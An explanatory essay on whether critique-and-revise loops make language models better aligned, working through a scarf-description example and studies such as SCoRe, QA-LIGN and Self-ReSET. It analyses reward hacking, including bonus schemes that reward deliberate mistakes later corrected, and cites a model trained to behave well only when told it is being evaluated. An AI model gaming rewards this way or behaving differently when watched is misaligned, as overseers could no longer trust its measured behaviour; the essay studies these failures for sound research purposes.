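# Does iterative self-critique make language models better aligned?

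## What a self-critique loop is and what it is meant to improve

A large language model is a program that continues a text with words that are likely to follow it. Developers train it further so that the continuation is a useful answer to a request. Alignment research tries to make these models do what their developers intend, and for years it has relied on people to compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. Since 2022 developers have increasingly had the models do part of this work. In a critique-and-revise loop, a model answers, criticises its own answer, rewrites it in response to the criticism, and may repeat these steps. In some versions developers then train the model on the result.

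Self-critique is attractive partly because machine feedback costs less than human feedback. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while a machine judgment costs less than a cent. Another attraction is the hope that machine feedback will keep working where human judges reach their limit. But Lambert also gives a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy and only slightly biased, while machine judgments are consistent and biased. Noise averages out over many examples and bias doesn't, so a self-critique loop could keep raising a model's score while moving its behavior away from what its designers wanted.

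### One round of the loop

Suppose a woman who sells knitwear asks a model for a two-sentence description of a hand-knitted scarf that is 60 percent wool and 40 percent acrylic. The model writes, "Wrap yourself in pure wool. Each scarf is knitted by hand." The description reads well, but its first sentence is false.

The same model then receives a second prompt to list any statement in the answer that the request does not support. Its critique is that the answer describes the product as pure wool when the seller described a blend, which would mislead buyers, so the text should name both fibres. A third prompt contains the request, the answer and the critique, with an instruction to rewrite the answer. The new version opens with "Wrap yourself in a soft blend of wool and acrylic." The loop can stop here or repeat until the critic (the model in its fault-finding role) has no further objection.

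The usual explanation for why a model can find a mistake it has just made is that checking is easier than writing. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, treats self-improvement as dependent on this asymmetry. Checking is plainly easier in the scarf case, since the critic only has to compare two descriptions of the yarn, but it may not be easier in every case.

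### Three designs

The simplest self-critique loop uses only prompting. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write, criticise and rewrite for up to four rounds without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The critique helped on some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. On mathematics, the loop raised accuracy only from 74.8 to 75.0 percent, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the answers was that everything looked good.

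In another design, the revisions become training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this in the first stage of *Constitutional AI*, guiding the critiques with a short list of written principles and then training the model on the revised answers. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic had to list required changes, the reviser had to follow that list, and the training set kept only the original prompt and the revised answer. In the scarf example, the model would be trained on the seller's request followed directly by the sentence about the blend, without the false draft or the criticism.

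The remaining design skips the rewrite and uses the model's own scores as the reward. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write four answers to each prompt, then write a justification and a score out of five for each answer. They trained the model on pairs of its highest-scored and lowest-scored answers, and the next version repeated the process with its own scores. The method still relied on human judgment, because the researchers started the model off with 3,200 human-written examples and with sample evaluations that they had checked against human rankings.

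### The vocabulary of training

A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. For example, a policy might have a 60 percent chance of answering the scarf request with an accurate description and a 40 percent chance of answering with one that promises pure wool. Training changes these percentages, but editing a finished answer does not.

A reward is a number that expresses how desirable a response is, and reinforcement learning is training that makes highly rewarded responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people indirectly. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to train a preference model, which can score any response. The first model generates new responses, the preference model scores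 them, and the training algorithm shifts the first model towards responses that score well. A classifier instead sorts responses into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and the share of responses it labels harmless can also serve as a score.

All such scores are stand-ins for what the designers want, and hard training against a stand-in can push it up without any matching gain in the thing itself, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore often penalise the policy for straying far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

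KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln( new(y) / old(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y. If training moves the scarf policy from 60/40 to 90/10 in favour of accurate descriptions, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If training moves it the wrong way, to 30/70, the divergence is about 0.18. KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, and here the change for the worse has the smaller divergence. Keeping a model close to its old policy therefore limits how much training can change it, but isn't evidence that the model has improved.

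The last term is distillation, which Lambert defines in its general use as training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A critique-and-revise loop can remove the need for a second model, because the model acts as its own teacher by critiquing and revising its drafts. Training on the revisions then teaches it to produce such answers directly, without the draft and critique.

### What "better aligned" has to mean

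Researchers have no universally accepted definition of alignment, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023). In a well-known proposal, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", even if it fails through incompetence. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much safety research in practice uses a definition based on behaviour alone, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, current models have.

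These definitions differ in what must be aligned and in the standard it must meet. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces the resulting confusion through the literature. A broad behavioural definition is the most useful for judging self-critique. Under this definition, a model is aligned to the extent that it acts on its designers' intentions across situations, including unusual ones and ones that nobody has observed.

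The second half of that definition is the demanding part. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes practical alignment, which holds relative to a set of inputs, from full alignment, which does not depend on predicting or controlling the inputs. A model that describes yarn correctly on 500 test requests has shown practical alignment on those requests. Designers need something closer to full alignment, because they cannot write instructions for every case in advance. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also discusses the need for sound decisions in unforeseen situations, and warns that the intentions themselves may be faulty. The definition does not address faulty intentions, so a model could be perfectly aligned with designers who want something bad.

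### Output, policy, disposition

"Self-critique improves alignment" can mean at least three things, and papers and headlines slide between them easily.

The output claim is that a particular revised answer fits the designers' intention better than the draft did. A competent judge can check this by comparing the two texts.

The policy claim is that the model's direct answers have become better on average over some stated range of prompts. Testing this requires comparing the model's answers to many prompts before and after training. Yuan and colleagues did this with the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4 preferred the direct answers of three successively trained versions of their model to GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.94, 15.38 and 20.44 percent of comparisons. This result applies only to those prompts and that judge. Lambert calls the paper pioneering,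 but he also calls its scores "unrealistically strong" and thinks that such models perform poorly outside narrow test sets.

The disposition claim is the most ambitious. A disposition is a stable tendency that explains why the model answers as it does and that persists when the wording, the judge or the incentives change. Having a disposition does not imply having feelings. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) borrows Aristotle's comparison between a person who does the right thing against a contrary inclination and one whose reason and inclination agree. An onlooker sees the same act in both cases. Zare points out that a language model's compliant answer may likewise come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a habit tied to the cues of a test, or a shortcut to reward. The paper is a philosophical argument with proposals for experiments, so it establishes that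 these cases differ in kind but not how often each occurs.

In principle, a disposition may be nothing more than a complete policy, since two models with identical probabilities on every possible prompt would behave identically. But nobody measures a complete policy. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can condition its behaviour on signs that it is being evaluated, its good behaviour in a finite set of tests is consistent with several incompatible accounts of how it behaves elsewhere. He also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt announced an evaluation and less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Because he created this gap deliberately, it shows that such a model can exist but is little evidence about ordinary training.

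*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation and related matters. Many scenarios included conflicting instructions or pressure that built up over several turns. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. Good behaviour therefore seems to generalise to some degree, and a test result is a better guide to untested cases than the worst-case proof might suggest. But this is a correlation across different models, and it does not show that raising one model's score on one kind of prompt will improve the rest of its behaviour.

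In the scarf example, the output claim is true, but the policy and disposition claims are false. The prompted loop gave the seller an accurate description without changing the model. The KL divergence between the model before and after the loop is exactly zero, so a first draft still has a 40 percent chance of describing the scarf as pure wool. Whatever tendency produced the false claim is also still in place. When another seller asks the same model that afternoon, with no critic prompt, to describe a candle scented with synthetic lavender, it writes "natural lavender".

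The shop could run the critic on every request. Its customers would benefit, and one could fairly say that the model and critic prompts together had a better policy than the model alone. The benefit would last as long as the shop kept running the critic and the critic kept catching the model's errors.

Suppose the developers train the model on thousands of such revisions, and its first drafts of ordinary product descriptions become accurate 95 percent of the time. The policy claim is now true for that range of requests. Then a seller adds that last year's text said "pure wool" and sold twice as many scarves, and the model writes "pure wool" again. Training had taught it to copy the materials from the request when nothing in the request gave it a reason to do otherwise. The designers wanted a model that does not deceive buyers, but either behavior would have produced the same product descriptions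 in training.

Evidence for self-critique could support three different claims: that the model's outputs improved, that its policy improved, or that its dispositions did. A study that reports better revisions has tested the first claim, and one that reports higher scores after training has tested the second for certain prompts and a certain judge. Neither has yet tested the third, which would involve checking how the model responds when the seller pushes back.

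## The loop as a reinforcement learning problem

When a model drafts, criticises and rewrites the scarf description, it makes a series of choices, each depending on the text before it. Reinforcement learning researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for which state follows an action, and a reward. Describing the loop this way shows which behaviour earns the reward. A carelessly designed loop can reward the model for making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it.

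### States, actions and rewards

In a critique-and-revise loop, the state is the prompt together with all earlier drafts and critiques, and the action is the next draft or critique. The transition appends that text to the state, and the reward is a score for each draft. Critiques get no reward of their own and affect it only through the drafts that follow them. The process is Markov because the state contains the whole conversation, so what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

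In the scarf conversation, the initial state contains only the seller's request. The model's first action is the draft that promises pure wool, which earns a reward of 0 because it is false. The state then contains the request and the draft. The next action is the critique, which is also added to the state. The last action is the sentence about the blend, which earns a reward of 1.

A policy has separate probabilities for every state. The scarf model has a 60 percent chance of giving an accurate description when the state contains only the request. That chance might rise to 95 percent once the state also contains the false draft and a critique that names the mistake. A prompted loop gets the higher chance by adding the draft and critique to the state. Distillation is meant to raise the chance towards 95 percent when the state contains only the request.

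In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a process from ordinary mathematics problems and named their method RISE. Each action is a complete answer. The model then receives a fixed sentence saying that its response is not correct and that it should introspect and try again. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The model never writes critiques, so training can't teach it to write better ones.

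To train the model, Qu and colleagues had it attempt each problem several times and then added a better answer after each attempt. In one version, a stronger model supplied the better answer. In the other, the model being trained wrote 16 candidates and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward.

With a stronger model's help and two rounds of training, Llama 2 7B solved 37.3 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, on its first attempt. A majority vote over five successive attempts raised this to 55.0 percent, while a vote over five independent first attempts gave 51.0 percent, so revising helped slightly more than starting afresh. Without a stronger model, independent attempts did better. Llama 3 8B rose from 65.6 percent to 73.8 percent with five successive attempts and to 80.7 percent with five independent ones. Qu and colleagues attribute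 this largely to having run only one round of training. Any claim that revision helps needs this comparison with independent attempts, because five attempts of any kind usually beat one.

### Why plain training produces no correction

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop with two attempts. After the first, the model receives a fixed instruction that its solution might contain an error, which it should correct if it finds one. The reward in training comes from an answer key, but at test time the model must judge for itself whether its first answer was wrong.

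The researchers first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples of its own successful corrections, then tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell from 55.4 percent on the first attempt to 41.2 percent on the second, a slightly bigger drop than before training. The model had learned to change its answers but not when to change them. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right fixed most of this problem, but the second attempt then improved accuracy by only 0.4 points. With another form of imitation, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of earlier answers but worse at correcting its current ones, because its new mistakes differed from the old ones.

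Reinforcement learning removes that mismatch because the model trains on its own newly generated attempts. When Kumar and colleagues tried plain reinforcement learning, the first and second attempts both became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model increasingly repeated its first answer.

They attribute this to two strategies scoring equally well on the training problems. A model can find and fix its mistakes, or it can give the best possible first answer and leave it alone. If training continues until the model solves every practice problem at the first try, a careful checker and a model that copies its first answer earn the same reward, so training does not favour the checker. The two differ only when the first answer to a new problem is wrong, because the copying model repeats it.

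SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, works in two stages. Stage one rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to hold first attempts close to those of the original model. The model therefore learns to treat the two attempts differently, and there are still mistakes to correct. Stage two rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r2 − r1)

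Here r1 and r2 are the rewards for the two attempts, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and α is a positive number that the researchers choose. With α = 2, the second attempt earns the following:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Own reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0 | −2 | −2 |

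With the bonus, correcting a wrong answer earns three times as much reward as keeping a right one, and spoiling a right answer is penalized. But the bonus doesn't change which second answer is best, because r1 is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt. After a wrong first answer the model can earn 3 or 0, and after a right one it can earn 1 or −2. The difference is 3 in both cases, compared with 1 without the bonus. The bonus therefore makes the second answer count three times as much in training, relative to the first answer and the KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10 in their experiments, which makes it count eleven times as much.

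A bonus like this could easily encourage mistakes. If the first attempt's reward included the bonus, a model that could reliably fix its mistakes would do best by making one. The first attempt would receive 0 + 3 = 3 if it was wrong and the second was right, but only 1 + 1 = 2 if both were right. According to the paper's appendix, SCoRe avoids this by training the model on each attempt using only that attempt's immediate reward, so a wrong first attempt receives 0 whatever follows it.

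More generally, suppose the first attempt also received a fraction γ of the second attempt's reward. A deliberate mistake followed by a correction that is sure to succeed would bring γ(1 + α), and two right answers would bring 1 + γ, so the mistake would bring more whenever γα is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tried sharing the credit with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, which is below that threshold, and the model went back to repeating its first answer.

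After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0 percent on its first attempt at 500 MATH problems and 64.4 percent on its second. The original model's score fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. The paper's headline figure, a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, is the difference between the original model's 11.2-point loss and the trained model's 4.4-point gain. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8 percent of the problems with the original model and 1.4 percent with the trained one. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent, though the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts was 2.6 points instead of 4.4, a difference of nine problems.

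SCoRe did better on programming. On HumanEval, a set of coding tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe scored 52.4 percent on its first attempt and 64.6 percent on its second. It repaired 15.2 percent of tasks, up from 7.9 percent before the training. Kumar and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to achieve a significantly positive result for correction without outside feedback. These scores are from 2024 models, but the incentive problem doesn't depend on the model.

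In one of the SCoRe control experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts gave a first-attempt accuracy of 61.8 percent on MATH, slightly above SCoRe's 60.0. When that model had to revise its answers, its accuracy fell to 59.4 percent. Training on a correction loop taught models to correct their answers, but improved their first attempts no more than plain training did.

### A whole round as one update

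The decision process follows the loop step by step. A coarser model ignores the steps and treats a whole round of drafting, criticism, scoring and training as one change to the policy:

new(y) = old(y) × exp( score(y) / β ) / Z

Here y is a response, exp is the exponential function, β is a positive number, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A large β leaves the policy nearly unchanged, and a small one moves almost all the probability to the response with the highest score.

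The rule comes from a simple trade-off. Suppose the designers want the highest possible average score but charge themselves β for each unit of KL divergence from the old policy:

average score under new − β × KL(new ‖ old)

Kumar and colleagues use an objective of this form, with a fixed reference model as the old policy. At the best new policy, moving a little more probability from response b to response a gains nothing further. The extra score, score(a) − score(b), must then equal the extra charge, which is β × [ln(new(a)/old(a)) − ln(new(b)/old(b))]. Rearranging gives

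new(a)/new(b) = old(a)/old(b) × exp( (score(a) − score(b)) / β )

which is the same rule written as odds. Real training reaches this policy only approximately. RISE comes close to it by training on answers weighted by exp(reward/τ), where τ plays the part of β. If the answers all came from the old policy, the best possible fit to them would be exactly the exponential rule.

The scarf policy's 60/40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of an accurate description. If a judge scores accurate descriptions 1 and false ones 0, and β is 1, each round multiplies those odds by about 2.72. The chance of an accurate description rises to 80 percent after one round, 92 percent after two and 97 percent after three. A single round with β = 0.5 also gives 92 percent. Two rounds with the same judge and scores are thus equivalent to one less cautious round, because repetition applies the judge's opinion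 more strongly without adding new information.

Now suppose the judge gives "pure wool" half a point more, because it reads better. With β = 1 again, each round multiplies the odds of accuracy by about 0.61, and the chance of an accurate description falls to 48, 36 and then 25 percent. The average score still rises every round, because the rule always moves probability towards responses with higher scores. A rise in the judge's score is therefore evidence that the training worked as designed. Whether the descriptions got better depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much training on the judge's scores improves the responses on the true objective.

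The exponential rule also leaves out a critique's ability to move the model to a state in which a rare response is likely. The rule multiplies old probabilities, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a very rare one needs many rounds or a very small β to become likely. If the model almost never mentions acrylic unprompted, reweighting its direct answers will take a long time to teach it to. With the critique "name both fibres", the model writes the right sentence at once, and the developers can then train on that sentence.

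### When there is no answer key

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but most requests that matter for alignment have no such answer, so a judge has to supply the reward. The decision process keeps the same form, but the rewards r1 and r2 are now the judge's opinions, and a bonus for progress rewards whatever the judge regards as progress.

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2025) tries to make those opinions easier to inspect. It breaks helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions under 40 headings. Some questions are yes-or-no gates, such as whether a response avoids giving specific steps to cause harm, and others ask for a letter grade. A heading scores −1 if a gate fails, and otherwise takes its lowest grade. The heading scores are averaged into one score per principle, and the overall reward is the lower of the harmlessness score and the average of all three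 principles. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness therefore gets −0.5, although its average is 0.5.

The model writes a draft, a reflection and a revision, and the rubric scores the draft (R1) and the revision (R2). If the revision is better, the reward for the whole output is

R1 + R2 + α × (R2 − R1)

If the revision is worse, a penalty replaces the bonus. This resembles SCoRe's bonus, but here a single reward covers both the draft and the revision, so the draft shares the credit. The size of α determines whether a better draft raises the total. If the revision is perfect (R2 = 1) and α = 0.5, a terrible draft (R1 = −1) gives a total of 1 and a perfect draft gives 2. With α = 2, the terrible draft gives 4 and the perfect draft still gives 2. Any α above 1 rewards a model for writing a bad draft that it knows how to fix.

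The judge in QA-LIGN is a frozen copy of the starting model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to answer harmful requests. Dineen and colleagues chose it because models with safety training often refuse to grade harmful text, but a judge copied from the model it grades may share that model's errors. They report that training cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in getting harmful answers, by up to 68.7 percent, with false refusals at 0.67 percent. The trained model still drafts and revises every time, so its responses are about twice as long as before.

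Another way to avoid rewarding mistakes is to start the model in the middle of one. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A separate guard model reads this reasoning and marks where it becomes unsafe. The researchers cut the text at that point, store the unsafe beginning, and later use it as the starting state of a new attempt. A verifier gives a reward of 1 if the answer is safe and, when the request is harmless, isn't a refusal. Otherwise the reward is 0. The model gets no credit for entering the unsafe state, because the training put it there. The unsafe beginnings come from the model's own recent reasoning, so it practises on mistakes it currently makes.

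The researchers tested the method on several models, including a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, this model gave safe answers 48.1 percent of the time before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised that to 70.5 percent, training with a fixed set of unsafe beginnings to 74.9, and Self-ReSET to 91.3. On HarmBench, which uses direct harmful requests, Self-ReSET had no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning (85.1 against 86.1 percent). The hardest test used reasoning in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 3.0 percent there and Self-ReSET 23.5, so even with Self-ReSET the model failed to recover in about three cases out of four.

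Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, put the loop inside a single answer. Their model can issue a command to delete its last few tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry on from there. Software removes the deleted text before the user sees it. A language-model critic sets the reward:

- 1 for an answer with no safety violation
- 1 for a violation that the model deletes and replaces with something safe and useful
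- −0.2 for deleting a violation and replacing it badly
- −0.5 for deleting harmless text
- −1 for leaving a violation in place

An answer with no initial errors receives the same reward as one whose errors were corrected well. The model gains nothing by making an error first, but it also has little reason to avoid errors it can reliably correct.

The results fit that incentive. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 24 percent before the training to 1 percent after it, but rose to 18 percent when the researchers blocked the trained model's delete command. Blocking the command removes a tool the model had learned to rely on, so the 18 percent figure may not be a fair measure of its underlying tendencies. Still, most of the safety gain came from deleting harmful text the model had already written.

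The critic's accuracy mattered less than one might expect. Attacks succeeded in 1 to 2 percent of cases with the main critic, which was about 98 percent accurate on 100 hand-made test cases, and in 2 to 4 percent with a weaker critic that was 82 percent accurate. This is encouraging for critics that make scattered mistakes, but a critic that consistently approved one kind of harmful answer would not train the model to delete it.

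### Training the critic as well

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model that fails a task may succeed after reading a critique, then fail the same task again once the critique is gone. The paper presents this as the motivation for its method, not as a measured result. In terms of the decision process, success in the state that includes the critique need not carry over to the state without it.

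Lin and colleagues train one model as both solver and critic. The solver attempts a task, and if it fails, the critic writes a critique and the solver tries again. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds, and otherwise receives the change in the solver's reward. This makes the critique an action with its own reward, which it was not in RISE or SCoRe. The critic's reward depends entirely on what the solver does next, so a critique that misdiagnosed the mistake would still earn 1 if the solver then succeeded.

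The solver also has to learn to manage without the critic. For this, the researchers take the revised attempt, delete the critique from the prompt, and train the solver as if it had produced the attempt unaided. They give each token a weight:

weight = probability without the critique / probability with the critique

Suppose the scarf model writes the word "blend" with probability 0.6 after the critique and 0.3 without it. The weight is 0.5, and the model learns a fair amount from that word. If "acrylic" has probability 0.8 after the critique and 0.01 without it, the weight is about 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing from it. The weighting keeps the model from imitating text that makes sense only as a reply to a critique, but it also means that the more the critique raises a word's probability, the less the model learns from that word.

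ICRL's tests cover mathematics, household tasks in a text game, online shopping and question answering. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3 8B trained with ICRL averaged 75.3 percent without critiques at test time. A similar method with a critic that doesn't learn averaged 73.3 percent, and reinforcement learning without critiques averaged 68.3 percent. The token weights helped modestly, since removing them lowered the average across the main test groups from 69.8 to 67.8.

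The trained critic was still useful afterwards. On the household tasks, the solver succeeded 90.5 percent of the time alone and 95.0 percent with its critic, although part of that difference may come from having another try. With a separate 32-billion-parameter critic, the solver succeeded 94.5 percent of the time, but the critiques were roughly nine times as long.

All these tasks have an environment that reports success or failure. If a developer used the same method for honesty or harmlessness, a judge would have to take the environment's place, and the critic would learn to write whatever critiques led to higher scores. It might learn to point out real faults or to recommend phrases that the judge scores highly.

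### Is a prompted loop reinforcement learning?

Self-Refine and other prompted loops are not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because they don't change the model's weights. They run a fixed policy for a few more steps.

Qu and colleagues are more generous to prompted methods, which they regard as pursuing the same objective as RISE with only the prompt to adjust. They expect limited success because the weights stay fixed, and their tests of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K support this. The model solved 66.4 percent of the problems at the first attempt. With three attempts under Self-Refine and a majority vote, but no reliable reward to determine when to stop, it solved 61.0 percent. When an answer key provided that reward and ended the loop as soon as an answer was right, it solved 71.6 percent.

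A prompted loop therefore starts to optimise something once a score determines which draft is kept. Suppose the shop has the model write four independent drafts and keeps the one that an accurate judge scores highest. The result is false only if all four drafts are false, so customers see an accurate description about 97.4 percent of the time, the same as after one round of the exponential update with β at about 0.31. If the judge prefers "pure wool", the result is accurate only when all four drafts are, and the figure drops to 13 percent. Selection can thus produce reward hacking without reinforcement learning or any change to the model. The shop could quickly reverse this by replacing the judge. If the developers had trained the model on that judge's choices, it would keep writing "pure wool" after the judge was gone, until they trained it again.

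## What a claim of self-improvement requires

Suppose the developers of the scarf model run a critique-and-revise loop on thousands of product descriptions and train the model on the revisions. They then announce that the model has improved itself, because 80 percent of its descriptions are now accurate, up from 60. The announcement rests on five premises, and any of them could be false:

1. The developers defined accuracy independently of the loop, for example by comparing each description with the label on the product.
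2. Accuracy rose by more than chance would explain.
3. The critiques caused the rise, and extra attempts, longer answers or a neater format did not.
4. No outside information entered, such as an answer key, a stronger model's corrections or fuller instructions.
5. The model still writes accurate descriptions when nobody runs the critic.

A company that only wants accurate text needs to know that accuracy rose and may not care why, but someone deciding whether to rely on self-critique for the next model needs every item on the list.

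### An objective outside the loop

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put the claim into mathematical form. They start from a utility u(x, y), which is the true value of response y to prompt x. In their mathematics tests, u is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The quality of a model f is its expected utility:

J(f) = the average of u(x, y) over prompts x and the responses y that f gives to them

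The loop has no access to u. It uses a proxy, which is the score the model gives when a prompt asks it to judge its own response. Developers turn that score into a weight w and change the probability of each response accordingly:

reweighted f(y) = f(y) × w(score of y) / Z

Here Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential update described earlier is the case where w = exp(score/β). In rejection sampling, w is 1 for responses that reach a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the developers simply discard whatever fails. The generation-verification gap is the true gain from reweighting:

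gap = J(reweighted f) − J(f)

The scarf model is accurate 60 percent of the time. Suppose its self-check passes 90 percent of accurate descriptions and 30 percent of false ones. Out of 100 drafts, 54 accurate and 12 false ones pass, so the surviving drafts are 81.8 percent accurate and the gap is 21.8 points. If the self-check favors the phrase "pure wool" and the two pass rates are reversed, 18 accurate and 36 false drafts pass. The surviving drafts are then 33.3 percent accurate, and the gap is −26.7 points.

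For a single prompt, the average utility after reweighting is E[w × u] / E[w], where E means the average over the old model's responses. Subtracting the old average, E[u], gives

gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when w and u tend to rise together. If the judge's own score replaces u, a weight that rises with the score cannot have a negative covariance with it. This is why the score kept rising in the earlier example while "pure wool" was winning, and why the objective has to come from outside the judge.

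Song and colleagues name three conditions for a real gain. The model's outputs must vary, since a filter can't improve a set of identical drafts. Verification must be informative enough to make the gap positive. And the update must be faithful, meaning that the trained model's direct answers are about as good as the filtered ones. If the two differ in J by at most ε, then

J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

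If training brings the scarf model to within 3 points of the filtered drafts, its accuracy rises by at least 18.8 points. If the update error is larger than the gap, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

### Which tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have had no training as assistants. They drew 128 responses to each question and had the model judge each response once. They used the correct answers only to calculate J.

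On GSM8K, the school-level word problems, Qwen-2 72B answered 81.7 percent correctly. The gap was 2.5 points when the model gave a short justification and a verdict on each answer. Several of the smallest models had gaps near or below zero with almost every judging method. With some methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

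Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model has to be able to do the checking. Sudoku should be an ideal case, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. On 288 small puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.82 percent and had a gap of 16.99 points, so filtering nearly tripled its accuracy. But the gap was −0.07 points for the 7B version and −0.84 for Llama 3 70B.

The Qwen-2 models correctly answered between 6.5 and 41.5 percent of the factual questions in Natural Questions, but their gaps were all below 1 point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check its answer against.

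That result doesn't hold for all factual knowledge. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Tests during training showed that the models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. More training usually closed this gap, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state a fact faster than the ability to recognise it. Frontier models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not state somewhat better-covered ones, and could do both with the best-covered.

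The main measure in these experiments compares how accurately a model recognises facts with how accurately it states them, which differs from the gain from filtering that Song and colleagues calculate. A model may recognise a fact that it almost never states, in which case a filter has nothing correct to keep. Davidson and colleagues also found that after they replaced an old answer with a new one in the training data, the models stated the new answer but accepted both as correct. A self-check with that flaw would let outdated answers through.

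### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own verified answers, then repeated the process with the trained models. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size.

The models' answers also became less diverse. From round to round, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models were losing correct answers they had occasionally produced before.

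A small calculation shows how both things can happen at once. Suppose the scarf model's self-check works on four requests out of five, passing 90 percent of accurate drafts and 30 percent of false ones. On the remaining requests those rates are reversed. If training reproduces the filtered drafts perfectly, accuracy develops as follows:

| Round | Where the check works | Where the check fails | Overall |
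|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 33% | 72% |
| 2 | 93% | 14% | 77% |
| 3 | 98% | 5% | 79% |

Overall accuracy rises by about 12, 5 and 2 points but can never pass 80 percent. On a fifth of the requests, the model comes to give inaccurate descriptions almost every time. The overall chance of getting at least one accurate description in ten attempts therefore falls from almost 100 percent to 88.

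Another experiment supports this explanation. Diversity did not decline when Song and colleagues filtered answers by checking them against the correct ones, but it did when they used the 72B model to judge the 7B model's answers, because the larger model also approved some wrong answers.

A loop that has stopped changing its answers may therefore have settled on wrong answers. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that self-correction without outside feedback converges across diverse tasks, and attributes its effectiveness to a fall in the model's uncertainty. In the scarf example, uncertainty eventually falls whether the check works or fails.

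### Gains, losses and noise

A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked both in 29 open-weight models. If A is accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B had a recovery rate of 35.0 percent and a harm rate of 19.1 percent. Revision raised its accuracy from 17.4 to 43.0 percent because it started with few right answers to lose. With the same two rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that started above 65 percent, and a model that started at 90 percent would lose about 14 points. A gain in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the same loop will help a strong one.

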